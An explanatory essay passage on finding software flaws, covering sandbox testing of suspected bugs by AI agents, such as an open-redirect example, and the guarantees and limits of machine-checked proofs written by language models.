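Analysers and models both judge code without running it. OpenAI's agent also tests suspected flaws, where possible, in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an attack can do no damage. It extracts the smallest relevant piece of the program and tries many inputs on it. For complicated conditions, it can use a solver, a program that determines whether any input would satisfy all of them. The strongest evidence of a flaw is a complete working attack.

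In the redirect example, the agent could extract the code for the check, the decoding and the redirect, then test it on addresses with different characters encoded. If `/%2Fattacker.example` sends a browser to another site, the test confirms the flaw without anyone having to trust the model's reasoning. Similar testing would expose the mistake in the WordPress plugin if the agent tried a suitable comment with the optional setting turned on.

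A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because the agent may not have tried the right input or set up the program correctly. Running the code is therefore a good way to eliminate false alarms, but it can't establish that a program is safe. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Security CLI Goes Open Source*, points out that OpenAI released the program that customers use to request a Codex Security scan but not the scanner itself. A company that doesn't allow its code to leave its network therefore can't use Codex Security, though it can run Semgrep or CodeQL.

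### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input at once. Somebody first states a property in a formal language, for example that a program never reads memory outside its own data. A person or a model then writes a proof, and a proof checker, which is a small rule-based program, verifies that each step follows from the ones before.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again, so its errors slow the work but don't make the result less reliable. This is much better than having a second model review the work, because the second model may share the first one's mistakes.

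Proofs were long too expensive for most software because they took experts years to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that specializes in such proofs. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. No person could review that much, but a proof checker makes human review of the proofs unnecessary.

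The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. A proof can cover inputs that such testing never tries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 test programs built from the libraries will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input under 64 MB, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

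Every part of that statement limits the guarantee. The proofs don't cover library code that the test programs never use, or inputs of 64 MB or more. They also don't cover most phones and personal computers, which have other types of processor and so run different compiled code. The proofs assume that the mathematical model matches the real processor and operating system.

A more basic limit is that the property covers only crashes and similar errors. The website with the redirect flaw would satisfy it, because the program sends the victim to the attacker's page and then finishes normally. To rule out the flaw, somebody has to write a property about redirects, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. For example, the flawed program satisfies the property "the program never redirects to an address unless the submitted version passed the check", so a proof checker would rightly accept a proof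 of it. The site needs a guarantee that the browser always stays on the site's own pages, and stating that requires a formal description of how browsers interpret addresses.

No proof checker can detect this kind of mistake, because it can compare the property only with what somebody wrote. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) therefore argues that developers of verified software should document exactly what they have proved and what they have assumed.

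Within those limits, a proof can expose errors that a model's review misses. Category Labs reports that using proofs on critical parts of the Monad blockchain uncovered bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

People still have to check that the property means what they intended. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human labor went into the definitions and statements, which needed dozens of rounds of review. People can have to check a thousand lines for a full cryptographic protocol, compared with a few for a short mathematical theorem. Succinct still found this significantly easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.
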